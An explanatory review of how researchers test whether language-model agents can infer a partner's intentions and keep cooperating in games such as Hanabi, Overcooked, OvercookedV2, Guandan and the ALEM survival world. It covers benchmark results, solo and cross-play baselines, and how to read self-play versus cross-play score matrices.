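# Testing whether language-model agents can read a partner's intentions and keep collaborating in games

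## What these tests measure and the games they use

A large language model produces text. To make it play a game, researchers wrap it in a program that describes the state of the game to it, extracts a move from its reply and carries out that move. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this program the harness. The model and its harness make up an LLM agent. Researchers pair these agents with another LLM agent, a scripted program or a person in cooperative games. The games test whether the agent can work out what its partner is trying to do, act in a way that fits, and keep doing so.

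One turn of the card game Hanabi illustrates most of the problem of reading a partner's intentions. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each of them sees every hand except their own, and together they try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a position with four players. The player to move, here called Ana, can see that the next player, Ben, holds a red 1 and that the red stack is empty. The rules let her name one colour or one rank and point out all of Ben's cards that match it. Pointing out his 1s would not help much, because he also holds a yellow 1 that nobody can use at the moment, so she tells him which card is red. Taken literally, this hint is nearly useless, since a red card could be anything from 1 to 5. But Ben can see that Cleo, who plays after him, has a blue 1 that Ana could have pointed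 out instead. He can reasonably infer that Ana gave him the hint because she wants him to play the red card now.

If an LLM agent in Ben's seat does not play the card, it may not have understood the game, and so missed that the red stack was empty. It may have understood the game but taken the hint as a bare fact about colour, and so missed Ana's intention. Or it may have read her intention correctly, written it down in its reasoning, and discarded the card anyway. An agent that gets this turn right can still fail ten turns later, when it has forgotten which card the hint was about. A final score doesn't distinguish these failures, but a test can measure the abilities behind them separately: understanding the game, inferring the partner's intention, choosing an action that fits the partner's, and continuing to do all three over time.

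*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tests each of these abilities separately except endurance, which requires actual play because no single question can test it. It takes 66 positions from four cooperative games and asks three questions about each: one on the state of the game, one on what the partner intends or needs, and one on the best next move. GPT-4-turbo and the other models tested did best on the state of the game. Most did badly on the next move, some worse than random guessing. Those models are old now, but their uneven results are a good reason to keep the questions separate.

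### Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Two to five people can play, with five cards each in a game of two or three players and four each in a larger game. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. Giving a hint uses one of the group's eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card or finishing a stack returns one token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the group loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or when somebody has drawn the last card and everyone has had one more turn. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

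Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify both the colour and rank of all 25 cards the group needs to play, so players have to infer extra information from each other's choices, as Ben did.

Hanabi scores are hard to compare across studies because papers differ on what a group scores when it loses its third life. Under the published rules, it scores 0. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi and let such a group keep its points, which they describe as standard in benchmarks for language models. A team that reaches 14 points and then loses its last life therefore scores 14 in their paper and 0 in one that follows the published rules. Bard and colleagues thought the choice might matter little when an agent plays with copies of itself, but found it mattered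 considerably with unfamiliar partners, who misread each other more often.

### Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. At every step a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. In the paper's experiments, a game lasts 400 steps, and the players try to deliver as many soups as possible.

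The kitchen's layout strongly affects how the cooks have to coordinate, and Carroll and colleagues built five layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. Under the rules in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), two cooks who head for the same square both fail to move. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better by passing onions across the counter than by carrying them around it, though players may not notice this at first.

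In Overcooked, unlike Hanabi, both players can see everything on the board, but neither knows what the other is about to do. Carroll and colleagues give an example with one finished soup and one pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the quickest plan is for the human to add the onion while the AI agent delivers the soup. But the human seems to be going to pick up a plate. An agent that assumes its partner is perfectly efficient expects the human to turn round and get the onion, so it keeps walking towards the plates, and both of them end up fetching plates.

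Partners can also have preferences that the score does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who wants to cook only tomato soup in a version of the game with tomatoes. The trained agent ignored this preference and added onions, so the pair made mixed soups worth nothing.

### The common-payoff game

Both games are examples of a partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it as a tuple:

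$$\langle I,\; S,\; b_0,\; \{A_i\},\; \{O_i\},\; P,\; \{R_i\} \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state describes the whole game at one moment: in Hanabi, all the hands, the order of the deck, the stacks, the tokens and the lives.
- $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. In Hanabi this is the shuffle.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $\vec{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ contains one action from each agent. In a game with turns, everyone but the player to move simply waits.
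- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive. A Hanabi player observes the table and the other hands, but not the faces of its own cards.
- $P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})$ is the transition and observation rule: the probability that joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and gives the agents the observations $\vec{o}$.
- $R_i(s, \vec{a})$ is the reward that agent $i$ gets when the agents take joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$.

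Bernstein and colleagues call the number of stages in the game the horizon. Each agent tries to maximise its total reward over those stages. Since $P$ and $R_i$ both depend on the joint action, an agent can't judge its own move without some idea of what the others will do.

In a common-payoff game, such as Hanabi or Overcooked, every agent has the same reward function, $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$. In a zero-sum game, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed (*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, 2025). The prisoner's dilemma is a familiar example. With typical payoffs, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player a higher reward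 in that round, whatever the other player does.

Because of this difference, failures can have different causes in the two kinds of game. An LLM agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have understood its partner and still taken the 5 points. In a common-payoff game, an agent gains nothing by letting its partner down, so a bad result points to poor understanding, inference or execution, provided the agent is really playing for the score. A prompt can request this but not guarantee it.

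The partner's mistakes also have different effects in zero-sum and common-payoff games. Carroll and colleagues compare two small games in which the AI agent assumes the human will play perfectly. This assumption is safe in the zero-sum game, where the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human errs. It leaves the agent badly exposed in the common-payoff game, where the agent trusts the human to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result available.

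It is possible to put the partner's intention into the formalism too. For Bernstein and colleagues, an agent's belief covers the state of the game and also the plans the other agents may be following. Considering every such plan is hopeless in a game of any length, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. On a toy problem with five states and two actions per agent, their improved algorithm got through four steps before it hit the limits of the machine. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, ask for much less in Overcooked. Their agent tracks only the partner's current skill $\psi$, meaning a stretch of activity such as fetching a dish:

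$$b_t(\psi) = \Pr(\psi_t^j = \psi \mid \tau_t^i)$$

The term $b_t(\psi)$ is the probability that partner $j$ is carrying out skill $\psi$ at time $t$, given everything agent $i$ has seen and done so far, $\tau_t^i$. A researcher can check this guess against what the partner was actually doing.

### Theory of mind

Working out a partner's goal from its behaviour is one use of theory of mind. Bard and colleagues describe theory of mind as reasoning about others as agents with their own perspectives, beliefs and intentions, in order to explain and predict what they do. First-order theory of mind is reasoning about another player's mind, as when Ben concludes that Ana wants the red card on the table.

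Second-order theory of mind concerns what one player thinks about another's mind. Experienced Hanabi players rely on it for a move called the finesse, which is available in the same position. Instead of giving Ben a hint, Ana tells Cleo that one of Cleo's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which does not fit yet, but the white stack needs a 2, so Cleo will probably take her card for the white one and play it by mistake. Ben moves before Cleo and can see her red 2, so he has to work out why Ana would lead Cleo into a mistake. Considering what Ana expected Cleo to believe, he can see that the hint only makes sense if he holds the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card, and should play it first. If he does, Cleo's card will fit, and the team will have played two cards for one token.

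An LLM agent's ability to predict correctly what a partner will do (literal theory of mind) is different from its ability to adapt its own behaviour to that prediction (functional theory of mind).

### Self-play, cross-play and ad hoc teamwork

How hard it is to infer a partner's intentions depends on the partner. In self-play, all players are copies of the same agent. In cross-play, the players are agents that were built or trained separately. Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of cooperating with a partner without having trained together or agreed on conventions beforehand.

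*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) made this a challenge for the field years before language models could play games. Its example is a group of strangers in a park abroad who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who has learned first aid, and they do not all speak the same language. The paper also proposes a way to compare two agents. An evaluator removes a random member from a team that can do the task, puts the first agent in the gap and records the team's score. The evaluator then does the same with the second agent, and repeats the process over many tasks and teams. The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

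Reinforcement-learning researchers began using Overcooked and Hanabi in 2019 because their usual method worked poorly there. That method, in which agents learn by trial and error against copies of themselves, had produced extremely strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues trained agents the same way in Overcooked and found that they did very well with their own copies and far worse with a program that imitated human play. The agents also did worse with real people, though the gap was smaller. In two-player Hanabi, Bard and colleagues trained agents that scored 20 or more with their own copies. When these agents were paired with each other, their scores dropped sharply, and some scored essentially nothing with any partner but themselves.

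Agents that train together can learn private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. The code fails when the partner was not part of the training that produced it. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with one method scored an average of 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 when their partners came from separate runs of the same method.

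Researchers usually lay out such results as a grid, with the same agents on both axes. Self-play scores run down the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of the other cells. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes cross-play as an easy proxy for whether a training method might produce agents that can coordinate with people. The proxy is imperfect because the programs may share habits that people lack.

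Self-play and cross-play mean something slightly different for language models. Two training runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm can produce agents that don't share conventions, so pairing them counts as cross-play. Two instances of one language model have the same weights, so when Ramesh and colleagues fill every seat with an independent instance of a single model, that is self-play. A good score there is weaker evidence that the model can read a partner, because the player interpreting a hint would have given much the same hint itself.

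### Three meanings of "long-term"

Studies use "long-term collaboration" for at least three different things.

Continuing to collaborate can mean working together through one long episode, such as the 400 steps of an Overcooked game. The agent has to remember what has happened, notice when its partner moves on to a new subtask, and drop a plan that no longer fits. The partner and the goal stay the same throughout.

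Continued collaboration can also mean playing repeated games with the same partner. Stone and colleagues mention a trading agent that has to work repeatedly with older programs nobody can change any more. Repeated games test what the agent carries over from one game to the next, including any conventions the two have formed. The protocol that Bard and colleagues recommend for Hanabi comes close to this, but the agent plays only one game with its teammates. It first gets ten sample games showing how they play with one another, and its memory is wiped after the game. This tests how quickly the agent adapts to strangers but gives a partnership no time to develop.

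Collaboration can also mean cooperating in a repeated dilemma, where the players face the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds and each would score more in any single round by defecting. When they keep cooperating anyway, it is usually because each expects the other to retaliate against defection. Reading the partner accurately can even make cooperation less likely, since an agent that can predict when its partner will cooperate also knows when it can get away with defecting. Delivering soup flawlessly for 400 steps in the kitchen game is no evidence of how an agent would behave in this dilemma, because the agent never had anything to gain by defecting in the kitchen.

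## Choosing a game in which the partner's intentions matter

Two agents can deliver plenty of soup in Overcooked without thinking about each other. Both see the whole kitchen, so at each step an agent can work out what the kitchen needs next, such as an onion for a pot that is short of one or a dish for a soup that is nearly ready. If its partner does the same and the two seldom get in each other's way, the score will be high. A high score like this shows that both agents understand cooking, but it's weak evidence that either can read a partner. Researchers therefore have to find out how much of a game's score depends on reading the partner before drawing any conclusion from it.

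### Checking whether a game needs partner inference

The easiest check is a solo baseline, in which the agent plays with a partner that stands still. If the agent scores almost as much alone as in a pair, most of the score doesn't depend on the partner. In Cramped Room, for example, either cook can carry out every step of making a soup. A lone cook in Forced Coordination scores nothing, but this doesn't prove that the layout requires inference. One cook can keep passing onions and dishes across the counter while the other cooks whatever arrives, without either having to guess what the other intends.

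Some games reward solo and joint work separately. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival world where agents gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. Some tasks give no reward unless agents act together. Others give a small reward to an agent working alone and a larger one to a group. The researchers report the reward for coordination separately from all other rewards, so a high total can't hide poor coordination among agents that do well alone.

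Another check is to hide the partner's actions from the agent. If the score stays the same, the agent wasn't using them. A drop is harder to interpret, because an agent that can't see its partner will also bump into it. Hanabi allows a cleaner test, because the harness can give a player the fact in a hint without the evidence of why somebody gave it. For example, it can tell Ben which of his cards is red without telling him that Ana has just chosen to point it out.

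A researcher can also replace the partner with a random or scripted one. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, show why this is useful with a toy problem called the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of twice as many bulbs. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone. The other Bobs had learned only the bulbs that their own partners used, a gap in training that can look like a breakdown in coordination.

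In Hanabi, a partner that acts entirely at random would soon lose all the lives, so it is better to script one that plays and discards sensibly but chooses its hints at random. Its hints are still true, but they no longer reveal intentions. An agent that scores just as well with this partner as with one that chooses hints purposefully was probably using only the literal facts. A lower score with the scripted partner is weaker evidence that the agent reads intentions, because random hints also tend to convey facts that are less useful.

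The remaining check is to ask whether the visible state already determines the best move. Decision theory has a measure for this, the expected value of perfect information:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a Q(o,a,z)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\left[Q(o,a,z)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the visible state without the partner's past moves, $a$ is the agent's action, $z$ is the partner's intention, and $Q$ is the team's expected score if the agent does $a$ while the partner intends $z$. The first term is the average score if the agent knows the intention before it chooses, and the second is the best average score it can get without knowing. Suppose the agent is a cook who has to make one of two equally likely soups, and only the partner has seen the order. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Guessing scores 0 on average and reading the partner correctly scores 20, so $V$ is 20.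 If the menu had only one soup, $V$ would be 0.

Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly in a full-sized game, but a researcher can sample positions and check whether two plausible intentions would call for different moves in each.

Whether the game involves chance also matters. Gessler and colleagues point out that if a game always starts the same way and its rules involve no luck, a team can play perfectly from a fixed list of moves. Each agent needs to know only which player it is and what step the game has reached, so it doesn't have to observe its partner.

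### LLM-Coordination

*LLM-Coordination*, the benchmark with three questions about each position, also has language models play whole games. Agashe and colleagues used Hanabi, Overcooked and two chase games of their own. In Collab Capture, two agents hunt a thief through connected rooms and can press buttons that control doors elsewhere. In Collab Escape, two agents have to repair two generators in different rooms while a killer pursues them. The team wins if either agent gets out, so one agent may do best by luring the killer away from the other.

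The harness handles much of the routine work. In Overcooked, it gives the model the walking distance from each cook to every useful object and turns a choice such as "pick up onion" into individual steps. In Hanabi, it lists the next card that fits each stack, because the models often got this wrong. It also adds two steps to each Hanabi turn. In the theory-of-mind step, the model is prompted to interpret its partner's last move before choosing its own, and a verification step then checks whether the chosen move is legal and safe.

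The table gives average scores when every player uses the same model. The bottom row shows the best reinforcement-learning baseline in each column.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit | Hanabi (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33 | 47 | 40 | 67 | 53 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 200 | 113 | 47 | 100 | 0.3 |
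| GPT-4o | 160 | 167 | 67 | 120 | 160 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 173 | 260 | 140 | 180 | 160 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 217 | 190 | 191 | 170 | 140 | 24.1 |

GPT-4-turbo beat the trained agents in three of the five Overcooked kitchens, but in Hanabi it scored little more than half as much as they did. All four language models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are out of date, and Ramesh and colleagues have since published newer ones for Hanabi. The contrast between the games is still useful for choosing one. Agashe and colleagues explain that an Overcooked player can usually find the next step from the state of the kitchen, whereas a Hanabi player has to consider what its partner believes and intends.

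They also chose Hanabi because it punishes mistakes heavily, and their tests suggest that this mattered a lot. Without the verification and theory-of-mind steps, GPT-4-turbo averaged 4.3 points and lost all three lives in every game. (That average counts the cards on the table, although the prompt told the model that such a game scores 0.) Verification, which asks the model to check for blunders, raised the average to 10.3. Adding the theory-of-mind step, which asks it to interpret its partner, raised the average to 13.3, a gain half as large. In the published sample prompts, the main description lists only the agent's own past moves, while the theory-of-mind step receives the partner's last move. The step may therefore have helped by supplying that information as well as by prompting the model to think about it.

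The Overcooked result also looks less impressive next to newer baselines. The trained agents in the table come from 2019. Gessler and colleagues later trained self-play agents that scored 259, 278, 214, 199 and 163 in the same five layouts. Assuming scores are comparable between the two versions of the game, these agents beat GPT-4-turbo in every layout.

GPT-4-turbo coped well with unfamiliar partners. It averaged 15 points in three games of Hanabi with an agent trained by off-belief learning, a method meant to avoid private codes, and 13.7 with a copy of itself. A conventional self-play agent's score fell from 23.7 to 11.3 with the same partner. Agashe and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but GPT-4-turbo may have relied mostly on the literal content of hints, so that a change of partner made little difference. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo scored between 80 and 200 with a program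 that imitated human play, depending on the kitchen and its starting position, but the researchers ran only one game from each position.

In the chase games, a greedy program managed half of the captures in Collab Capture but never escaped in Collab Escape, so Collab Escape seems to require more coordination. Across two Collab Escape scenarios run three times each, GPT-4-turbo escaped in five of six runs (83%) with the theory-of-mind step and three of six (50%) without it. In Collab Capture, it caught the thief every time, with or without the step.

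The question set has 198 multiple-choice questions, based on 25 positions from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from the chase games. Environment comprehension questions ask, for instance, how many onions a pot still needs. Theory-of-mind questions ask what the partner is about to do, what it needs to know or what its last move implied. Joint planning questions ask for the best next move. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly, and both GPT-4 models did well on theory of mind, but no model reached 40% on joint planning.

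Some of the theory-of-mind questions require little reasoning about the partner. In one Hanabi example, the model has to say what it can infer from its partner's previous move. The description already states that one of the model's cards is the white 5 and that the white stack needs a 5. If the intended answer is to play that card, the model can find it without considering the partner. In an Overcooked example, the model has to say what the partner intends to do, but it sees only a single moment. Without the partner's earlier moves, it can't infer this cook's intentions from behaviour and can only work out what a sensible cook would do there.

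Agashe and colleagues also found that, across models, theory-of-mind accuracy correlated with game score at 0.85 in Hanabi and 0.66 in Overcooked, which fits their explanation of the contrast. But they tested only four models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Environment comprehension correlated more strongly with Hanabi scores than theory of mind did, at 0.95, so the stronger models may simply have been better at everything.

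### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues suspected that trained agents did badly with strangers in the original kitchens because the strangers put them in unfamiliar situations, regardless of what the strangers intended. An agent trained with itself encounters only the situations that its own habits produce. If a stranger leaves a plate on an unusual counter, the agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

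To test this, they trained ten agents by self-play in each layout. They then trained another ten in the same way, but started their practice games from unfamiliar situations. They collected these situations ten times during training by having the agents play in every pairing and saving every tenth state. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents had no opportunity to agree on conventions.

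The gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the problem and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring the gap fell only from 118 to 71. They suggest that this layout has two equally good strategies, so two cooks who choose different ones may have a real coordination problem.

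Language models don't learn Overcooked by practising in one kitchen, so they won't fail in quite this way. The finding still affects how to interpret their successes, because when every object is in view and there are few good strategies, a generally competent agent can do well with an unfamiliar partner it doesn't try to understand.

OvercookedV2 gives the cooks something to find out from each other. The kitchen has several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random. Only a cook standing near the recipe indicator can see it, because each agent sees only a limited area around itself. Starting positions can be random too. Restricting the view would not be enough by itself, since an agent might work out what it can't see from the rest of the kitchen. The hidden recipe leaves it with no such way round. Three groups of layouts then give the cook who lacks the recipe different ways of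 learning it:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, at a cost in points. It can also signal by its movements or by putting an ingredient on a counter, but a stranger may not know the code.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button. The cooks do find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code by trial and error during the game.
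- In Demo Cook, they get neither a button nor feedback. The ingredient that the informed cook puts in the pot is the only evidence of the recipe.

Demo Cook comes closest to reading an intention from an ordinary action.

In the simpler Protocol Formation layout, self-play agents averaged 145 points with their own partners and minus 81 with strangers. Pairs of strangers often stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from unfamiliar situations, which had nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, raised the average with strangers only to minus 55. It helped much more in the simpler Demo Cook layout, where scores with strangers rose from 36 to 112. Unfamiliar situations can therefore account for part of the difficulty even in a kitchen with a hidden recipe.

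The agents in these experiments were trained by reinforcement learning. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested sequence models that are meant to adapt from a record of recent play. They trained these models on OvercookedV2 games rather than using an existing general-purpose language model. The test partners followed fixed scripts that the models had not encountered in training. The models often did worse than a random baseline and didn't improve as the games went on. Neither the amount of history they saw nor whether they saw the partner's actions explained the failure. The models may have failed to read their partners, or they may have been unable to do the cooking task at all. A solo baseline would help to settle which.

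### Guandan

Hidden information also exists in games with opponents, where a good score is harder to interpret. Guandan is a popular Chinese card game for two teams of two. Partners cannot see each other's cards and try to get rid of all their own as quickly as possible. If they finish first and second, their team gets 4 points and the other team loses 4. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language-model agents play without communicating against three kinds of opponent: a random program, a rule-based one and DanZero+, a strong reinforcement-learning agent.

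The agents planned in one of three ways. In plain planning, an agent considers its cards, the rules and the history of the game. In first-order theory-of-mind planning, it also infers what cards the other players may hold and how they tend to play. In second-order theory-of-mind planning, it considers what the others think it is planning. Over 40 games against each opponent, GPT-4-turbo averaged 3.78 points against the random program with plain planning and 4.00 with either kind of theory-of-mind planning. Against DanZero+, it averaged −2.97 with plain planning, −3.14 with first-order planning and −0.88 with second-order planning.

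Yim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind improves almost every model, but some of the improvements are small, and Baichuan2-13B did better on average with plain planning. A turn in Guandan can offer more than 80 legal moves, and the language models mostly chose from the first few listed, so a trained reinforcement-learning tool picked out the five best for them. With plain planning, this tool raised GPT-3.5's average score across the three opponents from −2.13 to 0.68. Adding first-order theory of mind to the tool raised the average only to 0.98.

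These scores also do not isolate an agent's ability to read its partner. The theory-of-mind prompts cover opponents as well as the teammate, so an agent that predicts only its opponents could still win more points. To isolate it, a researcher would need to hide only the teammate's past plays, or replace only the teammate, and keep the opponents the same.

### How tightly actions must be timed

Even when two agents understand each other, they may have a long time or no time at all to coordinate their actions, depending on the game. Tessera and colleagues classify tasks by the gap $\Delta t = |t - t'|$ between one agent's action at step $t$ and the other agent's matching action at step $t'$.

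A long-range dependence is one with a large gap between an action and the later action that relies on it. In ALEM, one agent may gather wood for a pickaxe that lets another mine stone much later. The first agent has to foresee that somebody will need the wood and remember the plan, but it doesn't need to know what its partner is doing at that moment, so a bad guess about the partner's next few steps does little harm.

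In a handover, one agent starts a task and another has to finish it within a short time, as when two agents in ALEM mine a block. Passing an onion across a counter in Overcooked is similar. The receiving agent has to notice what its partner has started, recognise that it is the right agent to continue, drop its own task and get there in time. It can watch its partner start before it commits itself, so it doesn't have to rely on prediction alone.

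Simultaneous action means that agents act in the same step ($\Delta t = 0$). Two agents may have to hit the same target together, as players of the strategy game StarCraft do when they concentrate their fire on one enemy. They have to choose the same target, reach suitable positions and agree when to act. An agent that waits to see its partner strike acts a step late, so it has to predict when its partner will strike or arrange the timing by message beforehand. In ALEM, the best of 13 language models earned only 18% of the available reward on simultaneous tasks that gave no reward for solo effort.

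Failures are harder to interpret in games that require tight timing. An agent may have understood its partner's intention but arrived one step late because it misjudged the distance. Turn-based games such as Hanabi avoid this problem, so they are better for testing whether agents can infer intentions. Testing whether agents can carry out a shared plan also requires handovers or simultaneous action.

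### Comparing the games

A model may also know a game from its training data, including the conventions that human players use. It can then respond correctly to a hint because it has read about similar hints. Yim and colleagues found a possible sign of this in Guandan, where GPT-3.5 with plain planning averaged 0.68 points with Chinese prompts and minus 2.00 with English ones. They attribute the difference to the amount of Chinese writing about the game, although awkward translations of card terms may have contributed. In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the underlying game, Craftax, helped. Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the Craftax rules and 8.8% when also given ALEM's own coordination rules and cues, so knowing Craftax was evidently not enough.

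The last column of the table is a rough judgement, based mainly on how widely the rules and examples of play circulate. Length varies between versions of a game. For example, *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as input, uses an Overcooked game of only 50 steps.

| Game | Hidden information | Communication | Timing | Length | Risk that the model met the game in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
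| Hanabi | A player's own cards | Limited hints | Turns; some hints need a prompt response | At most one 50-card deck | High: published rules and well-known conventions |
| Overcooked | None, apart from the partner's plans | None in the basic version | Mostly handovers | 50 steps in *VS-Bench*; 400 in Carroll and colleagues | High: the same five layouts since 2019 |
| OvercookedV2 | The recipe and anything out of view | Signals through actions; a costly button in some layouts | Mostly handovers | One episode, sometimes with a new recipe after each delivery | Lower, especially with newly designed layouts |
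| Codenames | Only the clue-giver knows which words belong to the team | One word and a number per clue | Turns: a clue, then guesses | A few rounds of clues | High: a popular game based on everyday words |
| Guandan | The other three players' cards | None in the study by Yim and colleagues | Turns | Until players empty their hands; a match has several rounds | High, particularly in Chinese |
| Survival worlds such as ALEM | Anything outside an agent's local view | Free messages | Long-range, handover and simultaneous | Up to 10,000 steps in ALEM | Mixed: familiar crafting rules, new coordination tasks each episode |
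| Role-playing worlds | Varies; often private goals or knowledge | Usually free conversation | Mostly long-range and handover | From one scene to many sessions | Mixed: familiar genres, but a researcher can write new scenarios |

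## Choosing the partners

The same LLM agent can look like a good collaborator or a poor one in the same kitchen, depending on who the other cook is. Researchers have six main kinds of partner to choose from:

| Partner | What a test with this partner can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Whether the agent can do the task as part of a team | Both players have the same habits and make similar mistakes |
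| Another language model | Whether the agent can work with a player whose habits differ | A failure may be the partner's fault |
| A scripted program | Whether the agent can work out an intention that the researcher already knows | The program does not adjust to the agent |
| A population of trained agents | Whether the agent copes with many styles of play | The training method limits the range of styles |
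| A simulated person | Whether the agent copes with human-like quirks, at low cost | The simulation may not behave like a person |
| A real person | Whether the agent can collaborate with people | People are slow and expensive to test, and they adapt to the agent |

A researcher who scripts the partner knows its intention for certain. Suppose one script always takes onions to the left pot and another always takes them to the right. The researcher can stop the game when the partner has picked up an onion and taken two steps, ask the agent which pot the partner is heading for, and then see whether the agent works at the other one. If the partner is a language model, its behaviour and its written reasoning are the only evidence of its intention, and the two may not match. But a script can't show whether two players can agree on a plan, because the script doesn't adjust to the agent.

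### What self-play rewards

Trained agents develop private conventions because nothing in self-play discourages them. Suppose one cook happens to leave a dish on the left counter early in training, and its copy responds by delivering a soup. The reward makes both actions more likely, and after thousands of games the dish becomes a signal to deliver soup. Another signal would have worked just as well, so a second training run will probably settle on a different one.

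Two copies of a language model share habits without practising together. They are likely to number the squares of a grid and interpret a vague instruction the same way, and to get the same rule wrong. If both make the same mistake, neither will correct the other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models solve mazes together and found that the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models. Copies may disagree less because they understand each other better, or because they make the same errors.

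Copies of the same model can still misunderstand each other. In one of these mazes, one copy of Grok-3 gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, while the other used (column, row). The mismatch was not obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are written the same way in both systems.

### The cross-play matrix

Three numbers summarise a grid, or matrix, of self-play and cross-play scores. Let $M_{ij}$ be the average score when agent $i$ takes the first seat and agent $j$ the second. With $n$ agents, the three numbers are:

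$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_{ii} \qquad\qquad C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij} \qquad\qquad G = D - C$$

$D$ is the diagonal mean (self-play), $C$ is the off-diagonal mean (cross-play) and $G$ is the gap between them. Here is an example with invented scores for three agents in a game with a maximum of 25 points:

| | Ash second | Birch second | Cedar second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ash first** | 20 | 8 | 13 |
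| **Birch first** | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| **Cedar first** | 15 | 14 | 16 |

The diagonal mean is (20 + 18 + 16) / 3 = 18. The off-diagonal mean is (8 + 13 + 10 + 12 + 15 + 14) / 6 = 12, so the gap is 6 points.

Ash has the best self-play score but averages only 11.5 points over the four cells in which it plays with another agent. Cedar averages 13.5 with the others, which makes it the best partner for an unfamiliar agent, even though its self-play score is the worst. Seat order also matters. Ash and Cedar score 15 when Cedar goes first and 13 when Ash does, so testing only one order would give a misleading result for the pair.

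Reporting the gap without the two means can mislead. For example, three weak agents that score 2 points with every partner have a gap of 0.

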